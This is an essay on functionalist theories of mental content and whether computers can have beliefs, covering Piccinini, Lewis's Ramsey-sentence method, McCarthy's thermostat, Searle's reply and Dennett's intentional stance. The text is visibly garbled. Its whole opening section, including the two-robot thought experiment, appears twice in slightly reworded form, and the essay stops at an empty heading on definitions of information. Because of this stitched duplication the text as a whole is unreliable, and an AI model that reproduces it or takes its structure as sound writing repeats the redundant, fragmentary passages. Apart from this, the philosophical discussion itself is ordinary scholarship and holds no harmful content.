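# Functionalist Theories of Mental Content and Whether Computers Can Have Beliefs

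## What it would take for a computer to have a belief

Functionalism is the view that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist might describe pain, roughly, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. In humans, some kind of neural activity presumably plays this role. On this view, if a silicon state in an android played it, the android would be in pain too. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), which traces the view back to Aristotle and Hobbes. Functionalism became a worked-out doctrine only in the last third of the twentieth century, after Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a programmed digital computer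 could pass for a human in conversation.

Belief here means the attitude of taking something to be the case, which need not involve faith or considered opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. If functionalists are right, nothing about silicon prevents a computer from having beliefs of this kind, but whether any computer does have them is a harder question. When people say that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris, they mostly don't mean much by it. To work out what it would take for the phone to have that belief, it helps to distinguish some things that everyday talk about belief treats as one.

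### Attitude, content and vehicle

One person believes that it is raining, another hopes that it is, and a third imagines it. They take different attitudes (believing, hoping, imagining) to the same content, which is what each state represents about the world. The content of a belief determines when it is true. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general rule that a belief that *a* is *F* is true if and only if *a* is indeed *F*. A belief can therefore be false, which philosophers call misrepresentation. If it is not raining, the belief is wrong, but the hope is only disappointed, even though it has the same content.

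Content also differs from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that has it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two vehicles with the same content. One vehicle can also have different contents, as when the pattern 01000001 in a computer's memory stands for the number 65 in one program and the letter A in another. The pattern alone does not determine which it stands for. Its content is derived, meaning that it comes from how people use or interpret the pattern. Original content does not depend on any interpreter. Most philosophers suppose that human thoughts have original content, since a thought about snow seems to be about snow whether or not anyone interprets it. A mental representation is an inner vehicle with content that the system itself uses in thinking or acting.

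In *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain*, Piccinini (2003) argues that a computer's states need not have content. He says that almost all philosophers who take the mind to be a computer have supposed otherwise, because they think computing is the handling of meaningful symbols. On his view, what a mechanism does with its states is enough to tell those states apart. Two programs can both add natural numbers and still go through different computational states, because they use different notations. Two chess machines can have states that stand for the same positions and yet play differently. We can interpret a machine's states once we have identified them, but they need not have an interpretation. Piccinini traces the opposing view partly to the 1940s and 1950s, when Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann wrote of machines that operate on numbers without explaining how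 anything in a machine came to mean a number. If he is right, we cannot tell whether something's states are about anything just from knowing that it computes.

### Two functionalisms

In *Functionalism, Computationalism, and Mental Contents*, Piccinini (2004) distinguishes two claims that are both called "functionalism." State functionalism is the claim that a state is a mental state of a given type because of its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functional role semantics, which Block (1986) and others hold, is the claim that a state has the content it does because of its relations to inputs, outputs and other contents (and, in some versions, to things in the environment).

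The two claims are easy to confuse because one extra premise leads from the first to the second. The premise is that mental states have their contents essentially, so the belief that it is raining could not be about something else and still be the same state. If that is right, whatever makes it that state also makes it about rain, so a role that makes it that state also gives it its content. Piccinini points out that adding this popular premise makes state functionalism start to look like an explanation of how content fits into the natural world.

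But one can reject this step. Suppose an engineer builds two household robots from the same design and trains them in different places. The first learns in a rainy town, and the second in a plant nursery where only overhead sprinklers put drops on the windows. After training, their circuits are identical. In each robot, drops on the window trigger an inner state R, which combines with the goal of keeping the owner dry to make the robot fetch an umbrella. Both robots now stand in the same hallway, and drops appear on the window.

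If R does enough to count as believing, a state functionalist can say that both robots believe something. Someone who thinks that present role fixes content must say that they believe the same thing, since the roles and surroundings match exactly. A defender of teleosemantics, the view that content depends on what a state was selected or learned to do, can say instead that the first robot believes it is raining and the second believes the sprinklers are on. That philosopher accepts functionalism about states but rejects it about contents, and I see no contradiction in that.

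## What it would take for a computer to have a belief

Functionalism is the view that what makes a state a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist might describe pain, roughly, as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a desire to be rid of it. In humans, some kind of neural activity presumably plays this role. On this view, if a silicon state in an android played the same role, the android would also be in pain. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), which traces the view back to Aristotle and Hobbes. Functionalism was fully developed only in the last third of the twentieth century, after Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with that of whether a programmed digital computer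 could pass for a human in conversation.

To believe something, in the sense used here, is to take it to be the case, which doesn't require faith or considered opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. If functionalists are right, being made of silicon doesn't prevent a computer from having beliefs of this kind. It is harder to say whether any computer does have them. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in Paris, but mostly they don't mean much by it. To explain what it would take for a phone to really believe this, it helps to distinguish some things that everyday talk about belief treats as one.

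### Attitude, content and vehicle

One person can believe that it is raining, another can hope that it is, and a third can imagine it. Their attitudes (believing, hoping, imagining) differ, but the content, that it is raining, is the same. Content determines the conditions under which a belief is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the general rule that a belief that *a* is *F* is true if and only if *a* is *F*. A belief can therefore also be false, which philosophers call misrepresentation. If it is not raining, the hope for rain is unfulfilled but not false, even though it has the same content as the belief.

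Content also differs from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that has it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two vehicles with the same content. One vehicle can also have different contents. In a computer's memory, the pattern 01000001 stands for the number 65 in one program and the letter A in another, and the pattern alone does not determine which. Its content is derived, meaning that it comes from how people use or read the pattern. Original content is content that a state has independently of any interpreter. Many philosophers suppose that human thoughts have original content, since a thought about snow does not seem to need an interpreter. A mental representation is an inner vehicle with content that the system itself uses in thinking or acting.

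In *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain*, Piccinini (2003) argues that a computer's states need not have content, so knowing that a thing computes leaves open whether its states are about anything. He says almost all philosophers who take the mind to be a computer have assumed instead that computing just is handling meaningful symbols. On his account, we can tell computational states apart by what a mechanism does with them, without interpreting them. For example, two programs can both add natural numbers but go through different computational states because they use different notations. Two chess machines can also have states that stand for the same positions and yet play differently. Piccinini traces the view he rejects to the early days of computing, when Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann wrote of machines that operate on numbers but did not explain how anything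 in a machine came to mean a number.

### Two functionalisms

In *Functionalism, Computationalism, and Mental Contents*, Piccinini (2004) distinguishes two claims that are both called "functionalism". State functionalism holds that something is a mental state of a given type because of its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functional role semantics, whose adherents include Block (1986), holds that a state has its content because of its relations to inputs, outputs and other contents, and in some versions to things in the environment.

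The two claims are easy to confuse because a popular premise leads from the first to the second. The premise is that mental states have their contents essentially, so the belief that it is raining could not be the same state if it were about something else. If that is true and a state's role makes it the state it is, then its role also gives it its content. Piccinini observes that, with this premise, state functionalism looks like a solution to the problem of how content fits into the natural world.

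But one can reject this step. Suppose an engineer builds two household robots to the same design and trains one in a rainy town and the other in a plant nursery, where drops on the glass come only from overhead sprinklers. After training, their circuits are identical. In each robot, drops on the window switch on an inner state R, and R, together with the goal of keeping the owner dry, makes the robot fetch an umbrella. Both robots now stand in the same hallway, and drops appear on the window.

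If we assume that R does enough to count as believing, a state functionalist can say that both robots believe something. Someone who thinks that present role fixes content must say they believe the same thing, because R plays the same role in both, down to the wiring, and their surroundings are the same. A defender of teleosemantics, the view that content depends on what selection or learning shaped a state to do, can say that the first robot believes it is raining and the second believes the sprinklers are on. That philosopher can consistently accept functionalism about states and reject it about contents.

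Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the idea that thinking is computation over inner sentences, kept the two apart in much this way. Adams's *Comparison Shopping in the Philosophy of Mind* quotes his 1981 remark that functionalism is "neutral, hence uninformative" about how states with propositional content can act as causes. Stephen Stich starts from a similar division in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book on folk psychology. On his account, a state counts as a belief because of its causal role, and the words after "believes that" specify which belief it is by comparing it with one the speaker could have. To say that someone believes that p is, roughly, to say that she is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would lie behind the speaker's own sincere utterance of "p". Anyone who says in this sense that a computer believes that p is claiming that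 a state of the machine matches a state she could be in herself.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism distinguishes using a state's role to explain why it is about anything at all from using it to explain why it is about trees in particular. A philosopher could also take a halfway position, accepting the first explanation but using something other than role to explain why the state is about trees.

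### Defining a belief by its role

Defining a belief as whatever plays the role of a belief seems uninformative until someone specifies that role, and early attempts to do so were circular. Behaviourists tried to equate mental states with tendencies to behave, so that believing it will rain would be a tendency to take an umbrella. But someone who enjoys being in the rain can have that belief and still leave the umbrella at home. The belief leads to taking an umbrella only when combined with a desire to stay dry, and that desire has the same effect only if the person believes it will rain, so defining either state seems to require mentioning the other.

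In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam compared mental states with the states in a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state S₁ and receives input I, it goes into state S₂ and produces output O". What a state leads to then depends on the machine's other states as well as on its input. But each state in the table is a total state of the machine, which can be in only one at a time, whereas a believer has many beliefs and desires at once. Most functionalists now prefer a method that David Lewis published in 1972, which builds on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. The method works on any theory, so a toy theory with one belief, one desire and one action is enough to illustrate it.

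1. Drops on the window tend to cause the belief that it is raining.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together tend to cause umbrella-fetching, and neither does so alone.

The method is to join the three statements into one, replace each mental term with a variable, and put "there is" in front of each variable (in symbols, ∃). This gives the theory's Ramsey sentence:

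∃x ∃y [drops on the window tend to cause x, and a recent soaking tends to cause y, and x and y together, but neither alone, tend to cause umbrella-fetching]

No mental word remains. Abbreviate the part in brackets as T(x, y), and the definitions follow:

S believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) is true of S, and S is in x].

S desires to stay dry if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) is true of S, and S is in y].

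The theory avoids circularity because it defines both states at once, by their places in a single pattern. Functionalists add that only one pair of states in each individual should fit the pattern. These states can be neural in a person and electrical in a robot. Role functionalists identify the belief with the property of having some state in the relevant place, which the person and the robot share. Realizer functionalists identify it with the state that occupies that place, so the person and the robot have physically different states that fit the same description.

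The toy theory is too easy to satisfy. Suppose drops on the window turn on one switch in an umbrella stand, a soaking turns on another, and a motor hands over an umbrella when both are on. By the theory's definition, the stand believes that it is raining. A serious theory would need many more clauses, and functionalists disagree about where to get them. Analytic functionalists take the clauses from common knowledge about the mind. Ned Block worried that such a theory is so liberal that the economy of Bolivia might satisfy it. Psychofunctionalists take the clauses from scientific psychology and risk making the theory too strict, since a creature whose states had roughly the causal pattern of human ones, but not the fine detail, would not count as having beliefs. A computer that reasoned well but never forgot things the way people do might satisfy a common-sense clause but fail a psychologist's.

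Few functionalists have written out the fuller theory, though Brian Loar did. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* lists the causal relations they mention most often. Reflecting on claims that plainly imply P tends to produce the belief that P. Attending to a thing in good conditions tends to produce beliefs about its perceptible properties. Wanting a result and believing that an action would bring it about tend to produce an intention to act. Someone who believes that P tends to assert it when conditions favour sincerity. Loar emphasised perception and action. This leaves open how many of these relations a state must have to count as a belief, and how reliably, and computers are likely to have some and lack others.

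Two further difficulties apply to machines. First, the clauses have to describe inputs and outputs without mental words, and a program that receives only text has no window to look at. One could say more abstractly that it receives the information that it is raining. Adams objects to this move when Fodor makes it, because if inputs are identified by the information they carry, the description of the role already raises the problem of content. Second, the Ramsey sentence removes "that it is raining" along with the word "belief", so it is true of both robots in the hallway. Defenders of functional role semantics reply that only a belief about rain would fit the role in a richer theory, one that included inferences from rain to clouds and wet streets. Teleosemanticists doubt that a state's present role, however rich, could single out a belief about rain.

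### Two senses of "function"

The two robots share a causal role but may differ in purpose. The word "function" can mean either. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and both effects are part of its causal role in the body. Only pumping is its purpose, because hearts exist today as a result of having pumped. A heart that has stopped still has that purpose but is failing at it. Ruth Millikan calls a purpose with this kind of history a "proper function". State functionalists normally use "function" to mean causal role, while teleosemanticists use it to mean purpose.

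Explaining content by purpose is attractive because it allows for error. Suppose the drops in the hallway came from a neighbour's hose. If training shaped R to respond to rain, the first robot has made a mistake. A philosopher who appeals only to R's present causes and effects must explain why R is not about hoses as well as rain.

Purposes are hard to fit into functionalism because they depend on a state's history, and two states with the same causal role now could have different histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three options for a functionalist who thinks that beliefs represent the world. The functionalist can deny that history matters to content. They can say that causal role determines that a state represents but not what it represents, which gives up part of the functionalist programme. Or they can broaden the notion of a state's typical causes to include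 what caused such states in the young organism or its ancestors. For a computer, the relevant history would be its design and training, and it is open to dispute whether those give a machine purposes of its own or only pass on its makers' purposes.

### Three theories of belief

Representationalists hold that believing something requires an inner representation with that content. In Fodor's version, to believe that P is to have an inner representation that means that P and plays the role distinctive of belief, which is to be available for inference and for working out how to get what the subject wants. To desire that P is to have a representation that means that P in the role distinctive of desire, where it supplies the ends of deliberation. Philosophers use "belief box" and "desire box" as shorthand for the two roles. Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner language of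 thought, while others think they are more like maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the model with a robot that stores a machine-language sentence translatable as "the chemical formula for water is H2O" and retrieves it whenever the composition of water is relevant. On this theory, belief requires representation by definition, so a computer that behaved like a believer but had no such representations would not have beliefs.

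Dispositionalists hold that believing that P means being disposed to act and reason as though P were true. Some versions, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's, also include dispositions to feel accordingly. The same entry describes Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if no one has looked inside his head. On this view, representations matter only insofar as they produce the relevant dispositions. Dispositionalism can be a kind of functionalism that defines belief by its effects and not its causes.

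Interpretationists say that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a being with a wholly unfamiliar language, and counted the being as a believer if this could in principle succeed. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts what it does. Neither requires an inner representation that matches each belief. Both accept that two incompatible interpretations may be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which beliefs the system has.

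### Deflated belief, and four questions

A belief ascription is deflated when it uses "believes" or "thinks" in a sense so weak that it counts as true if it helps predict what a system will do, or if the system merely carries the relevant information. "The phone thinks it is in Paris" is usually a deflated ascription. It helps predict which weather forecast the phone will show, and saying it commits the speaker to nothing more. A non-deflated belief is a state with its own content that can be false and that guides inference and action the way beliefs do.

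Interpretationism need not be deflationary. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist and treat talk of them as a convenience. Soft instrumentalists grant that beliefs are real, though less robustly than people ordinarily think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Dennett in the second group and compares beliefs to the equator, which is not a physical line on the ground but can still be used to say true things about where countries lie. Because soft instrumentalists hold this view of human beliefs too, it would be unfair to dismiss a computer's beliefs as mere patterns without saying the same of people's. The definition of non-deflated belief does not settle the matter in favour of representationalism either, since the "state" it refers to may be a condition of the whole system.

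The cases that philosophers argue over run from a thermostat to present-day software agents, and the same questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the state have content?
2. Is the content its own?
3. Does it play belief's role?
4. Is anything else needed?

A state has content only if it represents the world in a way that could be false. A correlation between the state and some external condition is not obviously enough for this, because a correlation can fail without anything being mistaken.

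A state's content is its own if the state would keep that content even if nobody used or interpreted it in a particular way. To decide whether it would, a teleosemanticist examines the state's history, while a functional role semanticist examines its present connections. Interpretationists appeal to an interpreter, but Davidson requires only that interpretation be possible in principle, so the content need not depend on how any actual person uses the state.

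According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs typically respond to evidence, interact with other mental states, and cause certain kinds of action. A state that only produces one fixed response to one fixed stimulus plays very little of this role, even if its content is beyond dispute.

Philosophers have proposed various further requirements. Fodor argued that thought has recombinable parts, because anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Some dispositionalists include a readiness to feel surprise among the dispositions that make up belief. Fred Dretske, who explained representation through the function of tracking features of the world, reserved belief for creatures with an integrated set of such tracking systems, acquired partly through associative learning. He thought the question of how rich that set must be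 was terminological. He may be right about the threshold, but a choice of terms could not settle whether a machine's states mean anything independently of its users.

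## A thermostat said to believe that the room is too cold

A simple thermostat has a temperature sensor and a switch. When set to 20 degrees, it turns the heating on at 19, turns it off at 21, and leaves it unchanged in between. McCarthy (1979) claimed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that such a device has beliefs, although its behaviour can be understood without psychology. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the claim partly to provoke people who thought such talk was just sloppy. On the simplest version, the thermostat has one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK), but no beliefs about the weather or whether the heating is on.

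He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, but most useful for things whose workings we mostly don't know. He therefore thinks it is legitimate, but barely worthwhile, to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat.

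Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is slightly useful when something breaks. When the upstairs of John McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve, but the two hypotheses gave him places to look. He would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so may help whoever has to fix it.

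### What makes an ascription a good one

To stop people from ascribing whatever they like, McCarthy proposes a definition with two levels. Let B(s, p) be a rule that pairs a machine's states with sentences, so that B(s, p) is true if the machine counts as believing p when it is in state s. An engineer can write such a rule by hand for one machine. McCarthy doubts that anyone could write one rule for all machines, so his general definition instead lists what makes B a good rule for a particular machine in a particular world:

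- The machine's beliefs include obvious consequences of one another.
- They change in reasonable ways, for example through observation.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, it believes them, unless we have reason to think it is lying.
- The rule assigns no more beliefs than it needs to explain what the machine does.

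The last criterion rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. A machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good rule for ascribing beliefs assigns it p in that state. The sentences that express these beliefs belong to our language, and the machine need not contain them or understand the concept "too cold".

The thermostat meets several of these criteria. Its three beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and lead to action that serves its goal, but it does no reasoning and makes no assertions. McCarthy also considers a rival rule, which gives the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he isn't sure which rule is better. The choice may matter less than it seems, because both rules ought to assign the belief that the room is too cold. Under the rival rule, that belief follows from the room being at 18 degrees when it should be at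 20. The rules would still differ on whether the thermostat believes anything about 18 degrees.

Neither rule gives the thermostat beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy remarks that the machines people have found useful so far rarely have such beliefs, although a program will need them if it has to work out what it doesn't know and where to find it.

The thermostat probably doesn't meet McCarthy's condition for legitimacy. If Ann believes that the room is too cold, we can expect her to fetch a jumper, complain, check the windows, or distrust a thermometer that reads 25. If the thermostat believes it, we can expect only that a switch will close, which is little of the information the words express about Ann. McCarthy refuses to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities", because he wants to ascribe such qualities one at a time. This is a sensible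 policy for building programs, but it doesn't explain why so small an overlap should count as the same information. He seems to have become more cautious. In the abstract of a 1976 draft, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he called ascribing beliefs to machines "correct and useful if done conservatively", and by 1979 he called it only "sometimes correct".

### Searle's hunk of metal

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) thought the thermostat showed what was wrong with the whole approach. The paper is famous for its argument about a man who follows rules for Chinese symbols he can't read, but Searle also asks readers to think for one minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Those beliefs would need propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, and they could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant.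 He says the thermostat is not a candidate for having beliefs of this kind.

Searle's main complaint is that the theory can't explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, because if it were true, minds would be everywhere. He also argues that it is false, since the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't. He thinks we speak of tools as if they had purposes and knowledge because they are extensions of our own purposes. Saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open therefore doesn't show that it has knowledge.

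Searle admits that he asserts the starting facts without arguing for them. He also overstates McCarthy's claim that most machines capable of solving problems have beliefs, taking it to cover most of the machines in the room, including the light switch. In a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that telephones and light switches believe anything. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system and the beliefs satisfy suitable axioms. For example, a child who learns that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot" has learned something true in terms she already understands. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he observes that complexity is not the test, since cars are more complex than thermostats but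 harder to credit with beliefs. He compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although nobody would need a number system for them alone.

This answers the objection that minds would be everywhere, but it doesn't meet Searle's further demand that the difference between the mental and the non-mental depend on the systems themselves, not on who observes them. If belief depends on the best way to express what someone knows, the thermostat may have beliefs for the child with the candle but none for the engineer with the wiring diagram. But Searle's list of what beliefs can be like isn't a good test either, because a dog that believes its bowl is empty presumably never believes it dogmatically.

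### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by using a certain predictive strategy, which he distinguishes from two others.

From the physical stance, we predict a thing's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. These predictions are reliable only while the clock works as designed. To predict what it will do when full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance.

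The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

His rule of thumb for the second step is to attribute to the system belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar who falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

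Dennett's intentional strategy works on the thermostat. The thermostat's sensor is in a room at 18 degrees and its purpose is to keep the room at 20, so it ought to believe that the room is too cold and want it warmer. We therefore predict that it will turn on the heating. Dennett says the strategy also works on clams, and on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He claims that anything whose behaviour it predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", provided the predictions are reliable and voluminous.

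### Giving the thermostat more to do

If thermostats and people both have beliefs, we need to explain the enormous difference between them. Dennett starts from how little content the thermostat's states have. He is willing to attribute about six beliefs and desires to it, but it has no concept of a boiler, even when attached to one. It would work just as well attached to a refrigerator, and its beliefs would not change. Strictly, it has a belief X and a corresponding desire Y, which we interpret as being about the room and the boiler.

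He then imagines giving the device more connections to the world. It has sensors in several rooms, a microphone that picks up complaints, and access to the weather forecast. It can also open vents, lower blinds and order fuel, and it has to balance comfort against cost. This device would no longer work if moved to a refrigerator, which has no occupants to complain or pay for fuel. Each new input, goal or way of acting narrows the range of surroundings in which the device would work, and with it the range of things its states could be about.

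When a candle heats the air next to the sensor, the simple thermostat's state is wrong if it is about the room but right if it is about that air. Nothing in the device favours either interpretation. The enriched thermostat could compare the reading above the candle with the readings elsewhere, discount it, and leave the heating on. Because it treats the room and the air by the sensor differently, there is some reason to say that its states are about the room.

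On this view, belief comes in degrees. The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) sums up Dennett's position as the claim that there is no "magic moment" when a system becomes complex enough to be a real rational agent. The post expresses doubts and suggests that it might be more productive to think of a chess computer as something its designers built to simulate a chess player.

Narrowing also can't distinguish the two household robots that have identical circuits and stand in the same hallway, one trained among rain and the other among sprinklers, because it only rules out surroundings that don't suit the device. Anyone who thinks the robots' beliefs differ has to appeal to their histories as well.

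### Whether prediction is enough

Dennett himself mentions a case that makes his test look too easy to pass. An electrician once explained to him how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning wants the best route into the earth but can sometimes be fooled into taking a worse one. The advice is useful, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that lightning has beliefs.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" for cases like this, which lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so we don't need to mention what it wants or thinks. Another animal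 gets food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. These episodes are united by the fact that in each of them the animal can do something to get food. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that resemble ones in which it can. Someone who sees the pattern can predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow", without knowing which movements it will make.

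An ordinary thermostat fails this test, because "when the sensor cools to this point, the switch closes" describes everything it does. McCarthy might object that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, while the beliefs he ascribes are the same for all of them. But "it turns on the heating when it gets cold" also applies to all of them, and it doesn't mention belief. The enriched thermostat does better, because it responds to things that are physically quite unlike one another, such as a complaint, a forecast and a sensor reading, and its actions, such as lowering a blind and ordering fuel, are just as varied. It is hard to say what these have in common without mentioning the comfort of the room. Bennett agrees that this is a matter of degree, but he thinks that some things don't qualify at all.

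The condition also helps explain how belief could be objective even if we can see it only from a certain stance. According to Bennett, Dennett holds that there is a fact about whether a thing's behaviour shows patterns of the right kind, and this fact doesn't depend on whether we choose to look for them. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs are weaker support for this. He notes that even when we have a program's complete code, simulating it may take far too long, and talk of its beliefs may be easier to understand than the code. He says that ascribing beliefs for these reasons helps us cope with the limits of what we can know and calculate. A being without those limits wouldn't need such help. It could predict each of the hungry animal's movements from chemistry alone, but it would still miss what the movements have in common unless it had the idea of getting food. Bennett would like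 Dennett to drop the word "stance", which makes him sound less realist than he is.

This is a deflated view of belief for the simple thermostat, because ascribing a belief to it offers only a prediction that we can get without the ascription. It is less clear whether the view is deflated for the enriched thermostat. Dennett applies the same test to people and would deny that there is a stronger kind of belief for the machine to lack. A pattern that meets Bennett's condition also exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. But a non-deflated belief has to guide inference and have content of its own. Good predictions are evidence that something inside the machine guides what it does, but they don't establish what that thing is.

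Bennett reports Dennett as saying that a machine has "beliefs" and "desires" only because of what its owners want it for, so their content seems to be derived rather than the machine's own. But Dennett also thinks that animals' beliefs and desires depend on what natural selection favoured their features for. If he is right, the enriched thermostat's dependence on its owners doesn't set it apart from us as sharply as it first appears to. Bennett rejects the parallel, because people ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. He thinks that whether a creature has beliefs depends on how it does or would behave in various environments. That would make it easier for a machine to have content of its own, since the account would leave out its owners' intentions as well as natural selection.

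### Two things called belief

Part of the dispute may come from using the word "belief" for two things. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes attitudes of belief, which people attribute to each other in everyday life, from cognitive states of belief, which some cognitive scientists posit as working parts of a mind. He argues that the two don't correspond one to one, just as the colours we see don't correspond one to one with the physical properties of surfaces. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look the same colour, and the striped dress in a famous internet photograph looks white and gold to some people but blue and black to others. Similarly, people whose brains are in different states can share a belief, and if the surroundings help to determine what someone believes, people whose brains are in the same state can have different beliefs.

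He concludes that attitudes of belief are real but relational. They depend on dispositions to act, react, think and feel that together make someone count as a believer to people who attribute beliefs. There would be no believers without people to attribute beliefs, much as nothing is nutritious except to some organism.

Curry writes about people and animals, but the distinction also helps with machines. McCarthy mostly asks when we may describe a machine as believing something, and Searle mostly asks what is inside it, so they are partly answering different questions. The thermostat has almost none of the dispositions that make people believers, and its one switch plays hardly any of the role that a psychologist would want a belief state to play. A more complicated machine could have many of those dispositions but no state that plays that role, or the reverse.

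The drawback of this view is that if beliefs exist only in relation to attributors, no one's beliefs have content wholly independent of interpretation, and the demand that content be the system's own no longer separates people from machines. Attributions can still be wrong, however. Attributing opinions about Waterloo to a thermostat does not give it any, just as calling a raspberry blue does not make it blue.

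In *Computer Thought*, Dietrich (1985) complained that artificial intelligence researchers used words like "belief" for the workings of their programs while ignoring philosophical and psychological theories of belief. He thought their explanations were often little better than folk psychology as a result, and that philosophers misunderstood computation. He proposed that propositional attitudes are a kind of abstract data type, which programmers define by the operations one can perform on it rather than by how a computer stores it. In Curry's terms, that looks like a theory of cognitive states. It leaves open whether a machine with such states would have beliefs in the everyday sense.

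### Self-knowledge and self-deception

According to one argument, computers would not have beliefs because they fail some of the constraints that the commonsense view places on what counts as believing, at least if believing something would mean having a sentence in a "belief box". The failure is easiest to see with self-knowledge and self-deception.

Suppose a computer has the sentence "the room is cold" in its belief box. To know that it believes this, it would presumably need a second sentence, "I believe that the room is cold", which is there because the first one is. Similarly, McCarthy says in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a machine introspects when it forms beliefs about its own mental state. He expects this to be easier in principle for programs than for people, since a program's whole memory is open to inspection. Self-deception would then be some kind of mismatch,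 such as having the second sentence in the box without the first.

A computer that searches its memory for a sentence about what it believes, or that stores mismatched sentences, is not much like a person who knows or deceives himself. If someone asks Ann whether she believes it will rain, she normally thinks about the weather and doesn't search her memory for a sentence. A man who deceives himself about his drinking has a motive for avoiding evidence, and he avoids it while half recognising it. A computer with mismatched sentences just has a fault in its records. If being a believer in the ordinary sense requires being the kind of thing that can know and deceive itself as people do, the computer has no beliefs, even about the temperature of the room. We would then have to either revise our notion of belief to include computers or keep it and exclude them.

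The argument's weak point is its assumption about how much common sense requires for belief. People say that a dog believes its bowl is empty without supposing that dogs deceive themselves. Searle thinks we find this natural because we can't make sense of the dog's behaviour otherwise and because dogs are made of similar stuff to us. Neither reason has anything to do with self-deception. If a dog can have beliefs without self-deception, then the absence of self-deception in a computer shows at most that the computer doesn't believe things in the way adult humans do. The argument also doesn't apply to any machine whose beliefs, if it has them, are not sentences in a box.

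## A bacterium and a fuel gauge that carry information

McCarthy and Dennett asked when a machine's behavior allows us to describe it as having beliefs. Fred Dretske started from the fact that a machine's internal states can carry information, which hardly anyone disputes. The height of a mercury column carries information about the temperature, and the rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, whether or not anyone looks at them. Engineers already know how to build machines with states like these, so if belief requires nothing more, many machines have beliefs.

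### Two definitions of information

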